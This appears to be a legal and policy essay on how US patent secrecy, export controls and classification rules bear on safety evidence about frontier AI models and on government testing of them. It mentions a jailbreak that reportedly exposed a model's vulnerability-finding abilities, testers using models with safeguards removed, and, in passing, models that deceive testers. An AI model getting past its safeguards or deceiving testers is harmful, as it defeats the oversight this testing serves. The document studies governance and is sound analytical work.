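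1. The inventor files an application, and the Patent Office checks it for subjects that might affect national security.
2. The office sends any application that raises concern to the defence agencies with an interest in the technology.
3. If an agency's head concludes that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order.
4. While the order lasts, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent.
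5. In peacetime the order runs for up to a year, and the Commissioner must renew it each time the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy.
6. The inventor can claim compensation from the agency, and can sue if the two sides don't agree on a full settlement.

The mildest secrecy orders forbid exports but let the inventor disclose the invention for ordinary business reasons. The strictest forbid all disclosure and require secure storage, as for a classified document. An inventor who deliberately breaks an order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison, and can lose the patent application and any claim to compensation.

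The table gives the Patent Office's figures for five fiscal years, as reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. "John Doe" orders are secrecy orders imposed on private inventors.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders withdrawn | In effect at year's end | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
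| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |

The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. Private inventors received about 11% of the new orders over the five years, and none in the year when the number of new orders nearly tripled. *Your patent sucks*, a video discussion of secrecy orders, gives a newer count of 6,543 orders in effect, with 18 "John Doe" orders in fiscal 2025. The web article *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, which is dated 2024 but includes later figures, gives the same total and reports 102 new orders and 30 withdrawals in 2025. Neither source is official, but adding the new orders to the 2024 total and subtracting the withdrawals does give 6,543.

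The most thorough criticism of the invention secrecy system is still the 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations. The committee found that Congress had never given a reason for invention secrecy in peacetime. Congress had passed the 1951 law during the Korean War, and President Truman's declaration of emergency kept secrecy orders in force without review until 1979. The law required only an agency head's opinion, which the Patent Office could not question, and the defence agencies had delegated the decision far down the ranks.

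A patent secrecy order could also remain in force after the government declassified the invention. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile made by Conductron, a Michigan company, in September 1970, but the secrecy order on the tile's patent application stayed in place until February 1975.

Inventors had little chance of redress. The Defense Department told the committee that it had received 29 claims for compensation since 1945, about one for every thousand orders requested through the military patent board, and had denied ten of them. No court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified or considered whether the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought "John Doe" orders especially open to a First Amendment challenge but knew of none. The Act may therefore have survived mainly because nobody has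 challenged its constitutionality.

The committee devoted a chapter to cryptography outside government. Intelligence agencies had done most of the work on codes until university researchers began publishing on the subject in the 1970s. In 1978 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. The government withdrew the order within months, after he and his university protested. With a public reputation and his university's support, Davida was in a better position to fight an order than most inventors.

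The committee concluded that inventors outside the defence world had to choose between disclosing an idea without protection and seeking a patent, which might lead the government to suppress the idea. Companies can also keep an invention as a trade secret and not apply for a patent. The Patent Office then has no application to screen or share with other agencies, so a training method that a developer keeps to itself cannot come under a secrecy order, however dangerous its disclosure would be.

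In 1950 testimony that the committee retold, a Navy lawyer explained why filing a patent application makes such a difference. He said he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's secret anti-fouling paint and they could not copy it in any reasonable time. But a patent application for the paint would deserve a secrecy order because it "tells the complete story". Many AI developers are in a similar position, since they let customers use a model without disclosing how they made it.

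Most safety evidence would not enter the patent system, because a test result or an incident report is not an invention. The Act could matter if a developer applied to patent a new safeguard, such as a filter that recognises requests for cyberattacks. A strict secrecy order would then stop the developer from explaining the filter to an outside reviewer without permission, even though the developer had invented and paid for it.

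### Export control and the order of 12 June 2026

Export rules restrict who may receive something without making it secret from everyone else. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. "Technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Giving such information to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". The rules can apply to unclassified, private information, so sharing a document that fails the ownership test may still require a licence.

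On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and complained that it did not detail the government's concern.

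The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the worry behind the letter as more serious, citing public reports that the method gave access to the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Outsiders could not settle the disagreement because the government and the companies involved held the evidence. Three days later, Rozenshtein (2026) judged in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear.

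Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The chip letters name specific customers, but this one applied to every foreigner.

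The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the risk of foreign spies misusing the models a reasonable concern but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide ban on it, since the regulation applies to particular countries.

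It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The Commerce Department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access, and this suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power.

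Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. But the existing rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By that standard, the possibility of distillation would not be enough to make access to a model a deemed export. The department's case looks weak on this point, though it would be much stronger if a developer gave a foreigner the weights themselves.

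No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the department ended the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick attributed this to his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Legion then dropped its suit, as its lawyers reported in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

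Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government had in effect created a licensing system for AI, with no published thresholds or formal testing process, by using a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. The controls lasted only 18 days, but the episode supports that view. Officials took a leading product off the market within hours, and a legal challenge could not have moved nearly as fast.

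The episode also affects outside review. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. A foreign government body is a foreign person under the export rules, so while the June letter was in force, Anthropic would apparently have needed a licence before the institute's staff could use the model again. The same could apply to a developer's safety reports if the department treated them as controlled technology. A British reviewer with the highest clearance in London might then have to wait for a licence to read a report that an American reviewer could read without a clearance.

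### Proposals to classify AI research

Some policy researchers have proposed that Congress let agencies classify private research on dangerous AI systems, as it did for nuclear energy in 1946. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether American courts would allow such a law. They also consider a licensing system for releasing models, and treat both as sound ways to restrict dangerous AI, though they don't say which should come first.

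The case for secrecy rests largely on the nuclear example. In 1940 physicists in the United States, led by Leo Szilard, held back a paper showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks their weapons programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result. The episode is a good argument for keeping some findings secret, but it does little to justify compulsory secrecy, because the scientists acted voluntarily, six years before the Atomic Energy Act.

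Any such law would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects scientific and academic speech. Courts presume that a government order forbidding publication in advance, called a "prior restraint", is unconstitutional. The leading national security case is the Pentagon Papers decision of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take from it the standard that publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" before the government can block it. But those words come from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion. The Court's own short ruling set no such test, so a future court could adopt a different one.

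The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the newspaper got them, but the government still had to ask a court to block publication, and it lost. A law that let officials classify AI research as Secret would face the same problem whenever a researcher decided to publish anyway. Prosecuting the researcher afterwards may also require revealing more of the secret to prove the case at trial.

How much First Amendment protection AI work would get depends partly on its form. Mark and Scher rely on *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic's encryption program. The government required a licence to export the program. The academic argued that this kept him from teaching and publishing his ideas, and the trial court agreed that his code was speech. On appeal, the judges limited their reasoning to source code, which people read, and did not extend it to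 object code, which only controls a machine. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights.

Most safety evidence is closer to speech than either of these, because incident reports and test write-ups are ordinary prose. A law that stopped a developer's employee from publishing such a report would therefore face the strongest form of the First Amendment objection. A developer that wanted to keep the report secret would have no reason to challenge the law, so lawsuits would more likely come from employees, outside reviewers and journalists.

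Mark and Scher expect a licensing system to do better in court, because it regulates the release of a product and can include procedural protections such as clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. The June letter to Anthropic came with no published standard for deciding when a model was too dangerous, so it would be a poor template for such a system.

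Mark and Scher think agencies could not set up either system on their own authority. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency decision of great economic or political importance. Congress gave that authority for nuclear information in 1946. It has passed no equivalent law for AI, and the executive order on classification could not substitute for one while its ownership test remains. Mark and Scher also warn that the normal regulatory process may be too slow for a technology that changes so quickly.

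The weakest part of the case for classification is the evidence of harm. In 1979 the government could point to the known destructive power of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher accept that nobody had yet seen an AI system cause destruction on that scale, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even the risk of human extinction. Their argument is also hard to test against past rulings, because *Bernstein* and *The Progressive* bind few courts, if any, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech or whether information can be born secret. Commercial research may get less protection than academic work.

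A narrower law might be more likely to hold up in court. If a company wanted to publish a working method for breaking the encryption that banks and hospitals use, the government could describe the damage precisely and would not need to persuade a judge that AI might one day escape human control. It might still struggle to show that the damage would be immediate. A lawyer opposing a restraint would surely quote Anthropic and OpenAI's assurance about their own cryptographic discoveries, although the companies gave that assurance while keeping the methods secret.

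## How government testing creates classified findings about private models

The government can create classified information about a private company's AI model by testing the model, and it doesn't need a new law to do so. The developer still owns the weights and its own reports, but the agency's questions and its staff's written conclusions belong to the government, so an official can classify them. A developer may therefore sell a model with a weakness that most of its own engineers are not allowed to read about.

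### From a lent model to a classified finding

Suppose the developer that refused to hand over its cyberattack report agrees to let the NSA test the unreleased model. It might give the agency's staff an account to prompt the model on the company's servers, or lend the agency a copy of the weights to run on its own computers. The company can see any prompt that reaches its ordinary servers, so an agency with classified questions needs a copy of the model on a classified network, or company servers that the government has approved for the same level of secrecy.

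According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, developers frequently give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. The public never gets these versions, which let testers measure what a model can do without its filters. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. By the time of the announcement, the government's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

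The testers then question the model. Some questions are harmless, such as asking it to find planted errors in a practice program. Others are secret because of what they reveal. A question about a flaw in a foreign navy's communications software, for example, shows that the United States knows about the flaw. The agency might also compare the model's answers with intelligence about what a hostile group can already do. Even if an answer came from public textbooks, the resulting finding could be classified because it would show what American intelligence knows about the group.

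When the agency writes up the test, some sentences of its report may be classified and others not. A sentence recording that the model solved 14 of 20 practice tasks might be unclassified. If the model rediscovered a flaw that the NSA had kept secret, the sentence describing it would be classified because the flaw already was. If the model invented a new attack, no earlier classification decision would cover it, so an official with original classification authority would have to decide whether to classify it. The attack would probably pass the ownership test, since government staff ran the test and recorded the result.

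The developer might run a similar prompt on its own computers the next day and get the same attack. If nobody had told its staff about the NSA's result, their transcript would fail the ownership test. It would be an unclassified trade secret, even though the NSA's copy of much the same text was Secret.

Finally, the agency decides what to tell the developer. It can brief company employees who hold clearances, write an unclassified summary, or tell the company nothing. A useful summary has to point engineers to a problem without revealing how the agency knows about it, for example by advising them to strengthen the filters for questions about industrial control systems. Even if the agency says only which of several models crossed a secret threshold, the developer may be able to estimate the threshold from its own scores.

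Accepting classified feedback can also affect a developer's later research. The Defense Department's protection for independent research covers only work that a company did without access to related classified information. If engineers read a Secret account of a weakness, their later research on it may no longer qualify, even if the company pays for it. A developer could reduce this risk by sending a few cleared security staff to the briefing and keeping its researchers away, but then the people who could fix the model wouldn't know exactly what was wrong with it.

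### Derivative classification

Nearly all classification decisions are derivative, which means someone marks new material as classified because it repeats or reveals information that is already classified. Obama's order covers incorporating, paraphrasing, restating or "generating in new form" such information, so rewording the information doesn't make it unclassified. Photocopying a classified document isn't derivative classification, because the copy keeps the original's markings.

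People who classify derivatively don't need original classification authority. An analyst at a contracted testing firm may do derivative classification but may not classify a new finding. The order requires derivative classifiers to identify themselves on the document and carry forward the source's markings. If they use several sources, they must apply the longest period of secrecy among them. They must also take training at least every two years.

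Much of this work relies on classification guides, in which an official sets out in advance which facts about a programme are classified and at what level. A guide for a cyber benchmark might make the tasks Secret but leave the total scores unclassified. Testers could then mark the classification of hundreds of transcripts without asking a senior official about each one. If the guide classifies too much, staff will repeat that error every time they use it.

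These rules also apply to text that a model writes. If a tester puts details from a Secret report into a prompt and the model repeats them, the transcript is Secret even though a commercial product wrote the answer. If the answer reveals no classified information, the tester should mark only the prompt. The order also directs derivative classifiers to put the classified parts in a separate addendum when practicable, or to write the document so that it can circulate at the lowest possible level. An agency that does this will often have something it can give the developer.

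A document doesn't become classified just because it covers the same subject as a classified one. The developer wrote its cyberattack report before the NSA ran any test, and used no classified information. If the report describes the same flaw as a Secret NSA file, the company's copy stays unclassified, although officials who noticed the overlap would probably ask the company to keep quiet about the flaw.

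### The nuclear tests of Claude

The best-documented example of an agency turning secret knowledge into something a developer can use involves nuclear weapons. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, to find out whether its Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic says these risks are hard for a private company to evaluate alone because nuclear information is so sensitive. If a model describes a weapon component, the company's staff may be unable to tell whether the description is right, because the facts they would check it against are classified.

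In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA official Wendin Smith made a similar case for the agency's role, describing its expertise as "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". Smith also saw a national security need to test whether AI systems could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks.

NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. Anthropic has described this work only in outline, without the questions, the answers or any score for Claude's knowledge of weapons. The agency was also a possible customer, since Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments.

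After the red-teaming, the two sides built a filter in the following steps:

1. The NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate possible weapons development from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, which here means an AI system that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts, and ran them through the classifier.
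4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic refined it and repeated the cycle.

With artificial prompts, Anthropic did not have to give the government its users' conversations, and the NNSA did not have to give Anthropic classified test questions. According to Anthropic, the agency had written the list of indicators at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company's team. The list was not necessarily unclassified, but it could hardly have been Secret, since Anthropic ran the resulting filter on ordinary commercial traffic and promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

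In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning, whereas in real use nearly all conversations are harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts, so about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless nuclear conversations could still, by chance, flag none in a sample of 80.

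Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. After events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A further step, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was switched on. This is encouraging, though red-teamers' deliberately alarming prompts may be easier to catch than those of a spy who is patient and careful.

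The accuracy figures measure the filter, not how much Claude knows about weapons. The test prompts came from the NNSA, which also supplied the list the filter was built on, so the test couldn't reveal a gap in the list. The NNSA may have left out some subjects because even naming them would reveal a secret. It could cover such a subject with a broader category, but the filter would then block more harmless questions. Anthropic's staff would not know which the agency had done.

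It is unclear whether the nuclear testing has continued. In early 2026, President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, which had told the Energy Department to develop classified and unclassified nuclear tests for AI models. The new memorandum's public text allows agencies' partnerships with willing companies to include joint red-team exercises but does not mention nuclear tests.

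### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

For cyberattacks, the government has set up a standing classified process. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a test of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers.

The section calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models and set the threshold at which one becomes a covered frontier model. "Classified" describes the process there, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is classified as well. Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't apply to a model's knowledge of pathogens or its tendency to deceive testers.

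The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the President's science and technology assistant. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. In practice the director probably controls both, since nobody can apply a threshold without knowing what it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order never defines a covered frontier model, so a developer can't tell from the public text whether its model is one.

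The agencies are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order doesn't define "appropriate" or give developers a right to see the results for their own models. It does allow sharing with researchers, who might include outside reviewers.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not from public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March, the government's access could start on 30 January, and the public might not get the model until months after the partners did.

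This access comes with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the details to the framework, and those details will determine which officials can work with the model, what they can do with it, and perhaps whether the government gains enough control over a lent copy to classify it. Both sides might also be unable to publish a finding, the agency because of a promise to the company and the company because the agency had classified it.

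The Congressional Research Service says that companies taking part may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results. If so, the government could obtain a good deal of safety evidence through the process. The Service also warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

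Section 3 ends with a statement that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. That statement covers only Section 3, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order to sue.

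### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was finished but declined to publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. People can therefore read the framework without a clearance, but only if an official or a company shares a copy.

Some companies know much more about the framework than others. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of it and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They wanted to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. Meta, Nvidia and others joined a later meeting, but the White House announced no agreements afterward. The framework reportedly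 leaves out open models, which would be a large gap if they were nearly as capable of cyberattacks as closed models.

The NSA wants access to "all" AI models, according to a top official (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency tested a given model before its release.

The government had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News. The campaign group Protect Democracy had already sued for it, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes. The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of substance was blacked out.

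The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether participating developers may still share models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before release, so a restriction on sharing could shut out one of the few government testers outside the United States.

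### The testing centre's public reports

Before the order, NIST's testing centre published some of its findings. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, and NIST posted the results. The centre had earlier reported serious security flaws in other DeepSeek models, and its findings helped American businesses decide whether to use them.

In June, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Commerce Department had already removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

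The pause drew objections from the President's own party. A letter reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. According to the letter, the order also lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers, but the order's text does not clearly give the director that power.

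In November the Associated Press reported, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Two former officials told the AP that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House could then alter or mute findings, while others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more influence and money.

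The pause was not complete. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and that assessment probably came out after the pause began. In October, the centre's parent agency joined the NSA and CISA in publishing guidance on AI incidents, and Scale AI published results from DualChem, the chemistry test it had developed with the centre. On 24 November, the centre asked for public comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" here means how much more someone can do at a task, such as making a weapon, with an AI system than without it.

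The draft is about how to measure this extra help, not how much any particular model gives. The incident guidance is also about method, and DualChem's results came from a company. None of the four is the centre's own assessment of a leading American model, which someone checking a US developer's safety commitments would most want to read.

An order to stop publishing doesn't classify anything. The centre's job is to lead unclassified evaluations, and a report on one of them stays unclassified while it is unpublished. An official would have to meet the conditions in Obama's order to classify the report, but not to delay it.

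### What each party can see

The table shows what each party can normally see when an agency tests a private model with classified questions. Agreements between the developer and the agency can change the details.

| Party | Can normally see | Can't normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own model and tests, and any summary the agency gives it | The classified questions and findings, unless the agency shares them with cleared staff |
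| Testing agency | The model access and documents that the developer agreed to provide, and its own findings | Company records outside the agreement, such as logs of internal use |
| Cleared outsider | Classified findings that the agency agrees they need for their work | The developer's private files, unless the developer shares them |
| Uncleared reviewer | Whatever the developer shares under a nondisclosure agreement | The classified benchmark, threshold and findings |
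| Congress | Classified briefings, mostly through committees | The developer's private files, unless the company provides them or a committee demands them |
| Public | The order, published test methods and what the company chooses to announce | The framework, the threshold and the NSA's findings |

The agency and the developer each have information that the other lacks. The agency might know that a model can break into a certain kind of network but not that the company's staff have used the same model for months without monitoring. A developer with excellent monitoring might still be unaware that its model can break into that kind of network.

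Their office entitles members of Congress to receive classified information without a clearance, but their staff need one. Members still depend on agencies to tell them that there is something to ask about. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would decide that a model was a national security risk, and what appeal a developer would have. Campus Technology reported that they wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Such an annex lets officials keep the dangerous details secret without withholding the whole answer.

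### Company models on classified networks

Agencies also use commercial models for their own secret work. Under National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, defence and intelligence agencies must give their staff the most advanced models without delay and set up exchanges to share models across separate secure networks. A developer might reasonably worry that its model will become a state secret once a copy runs on a Secret network.

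A developer's original model generally doesn't become classified when an agency puts a copy on a Secret network. The original's weights are unchanged, and they reveal nothing about the government. Similarly, a commercial word processor doesn't become classified when an analyst uses it to write a Secret memo. The developer shouldn't expect the agency's copy to be returned, though, because staff must handle everything on a Secret network carefully and can't simply copy a file back out.

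Using a model doesn't normally change its weights. The model holds the prompt in temporary memory while it works out an answer, and the agency's computers may log both. The prompts, answers and logs can all be classified while the weights stay as the company made them. An agency can also connect the model to a library of Secret documents to look up facts as it answers. The documents stay in the library, so someone who stole only the weights would learn nothing from the documents.

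Training is different because it changes the weights. If an agency trains the model further on classified reports, it adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the text of those reports. Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and can repeat them in response to certain prompts. The new weights could therefore reveal classified information in a new form, which derivative classification covers. They would also pass the ownership test, because the agency produced them or had them produced.

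The company's original weights would still be unclassified, since the retrained version is a separate file. Some training methods leave the original weights as they are and store the changes in a small additional file. The agency could then treat that file, and any copy of the model combined with it, as classified.

Deciding how secret a retrained model is would be harder than marking a document. A model trained on one Secret report among millions of ordinary pages may have retained nothing from it, but nobody can confirm this by reading the model's billions of weights. Testers can ask the model questions and check whether the answers reveal anything secret, though a clean result may mean only that they asked the wrong questions. The cautious course is to give the new weights the highest classification of anything in the training data, but then the developer's uncleared engineers can't examine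 the version the agency uses.

Memorandum 11 contains no public rule on when weights become classified or on training with classified data. It called for a classified annex within 90 days, which may address either. It also directed the NSA and others to submit standard methods for testing models "at appropriate classification levels", with publication where appropriate, so some methods may become public even if the results do not.

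Another of the memorandum's rules can make a developer's own safety evidence less useful. The White House wants agencies to ensure that no company can disable a model the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a developer found that its model could be tricked into leaking passwords and fixed the commercial version, it would need the government's approval to make the same fix on the classified network. If approval came late, a review of the commercial version would be a poor guide to the one soldiers were using, and the developer might not be free to explain how the two differed.

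## What a clearance changes when the material is unclassified

Suppose the developer changes its mind and shows its cyberattack report to the reviewer with the Top Secret clearance. The report is still unclassified, because it belongs to the company and no agency controls it. The reviewer's clearance comes with a finding of eligibility, a nondisclosure agreement with the government, some exposure to prosecution and, in many cases, a duty to let officials read drafts before publication. Hardly any of this applies to the company's report. The reviewer has to keep it secret because of a contract with the developer and trade secret law, which would equally bind someone without a clearance.

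### Eligibility and the nondisclosure agreement

An academic can't apply for a clearance independently. An employing or sponsoring agency investigates the person and grants it, according to the *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* from ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prescribed standard forms* describes the nondisclosure agreement as one between the United States and an employee of the government or of its contractors, licensees or grantees. An independent reviewer therefore usually needs a formal tie to an agency to get a clearance, and the clearance covers only classified information.

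The US government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (SF-312) requires signers to keep classified information secret, whether or not it is marked. It also covers information that meets the standards for classification while an official is deciding whether to classify it. The developer's report is neither, since nobody has classified it or is considering whether to.

A 2009 version of the regulation, *Title 32 CFR 2003.20*, made this limit explicit by excluding unclassified information that an official might later classify but was not yet considering for classification. It also made signers liable only if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the information was classified or under consideration. The current regulation omits both passages. The exclusion still follows from the form's wording, but signers now have less to rely on for the knowledge requirement.

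The agreement does affect unclassified material in one way, because signers who are unsure whether information is classified must check with an authorised official before disclosing it. Suppose the reviewer has also read a Secret NSA file about the flaw that the developer's report describes. The report stays unclassified, but the reviewer could reveal what the NSA knows by confirming it. The reviewer would therefore have to ask an official before discussing the flaw in any detail, whereas an uncleared colleague could discuss it with anyone the contract allowed.

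People who break the nondisclosure agreement can lose their clearance, their job and any money they earned from the disclosure, and the government can ask a court to block the disclosure. The agreement binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing. A leak of the developer's unclassified report would not breach the agreement, even if it badly hurt the company.

### Criminal law and the Espionage Act

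SF-312 also lists criminal laws that signers might break, some of which apply only to classified information. Section 798 of the federal criminal code protects classified information about codes and communications intelligence, and section 1924 punishes officials, contractors and consultants who keep classified documents in unauthorised places. Neither covers a company's unclassified report, even one about cryptography.

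Section 793, the main part of the Espionage Act, is harder to rule out for unclassified material because its text never mentions classification. It covers documents and information "relating to the national defense", a phrase that could describe a report on how well a model attacks military networks. It also applies to everyone, with or without a clearance.

Courts have narrowed the Espionage Act's phrase "relating to the national defense". In 1945 a federal appeals court threw out the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had sent Germany reports on American aircraft compiled from magazines, trade exhibits and conversations with factory employees. The court reasoned that people could lawfully pass on information that the armed services had never thought necessary to withhold. In *United States v. Morison* (1988), the case of a Navy analyst who gave satellite photographs to a magazine,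 another appeals court approved a jury instruction that the information had to be "closely held". The trial judge in *United States v. Rosen* (2006) took this to mean closely held by the US government.

On that reading, a report that the developer keeps to itself is a company secret and falls outside the Act. If an agency keeps a copy in confidence, prosecutors could argue that the government is now holding the information closely too. That argument looks weak as long as the company is free to publish the report. A clearance doesn't change what prosecutors must prove, though a defendant who has had security training will find it harder to plead ignorance.

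### Review before publication

The duty to submit writing for review comes from agreements and rules other than SF-312. People who receive sensitive compartmented information, which is mostly intelligence material under extra controls, sign a separate form. It requires them to submit any writing that contains such information, draws on it or describes related activities, and the agency has up to 30 working days to respond. Government rules also bar cleared contractors from publishing even unclassified information about a classified contract without approval.

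Writers can be penalized for publishing a text that contains no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it to the agency for review, which his employment agreement required him to do. Although the government accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information, the Supreme Court ordered Snepp in 1980 to hand over the profits.

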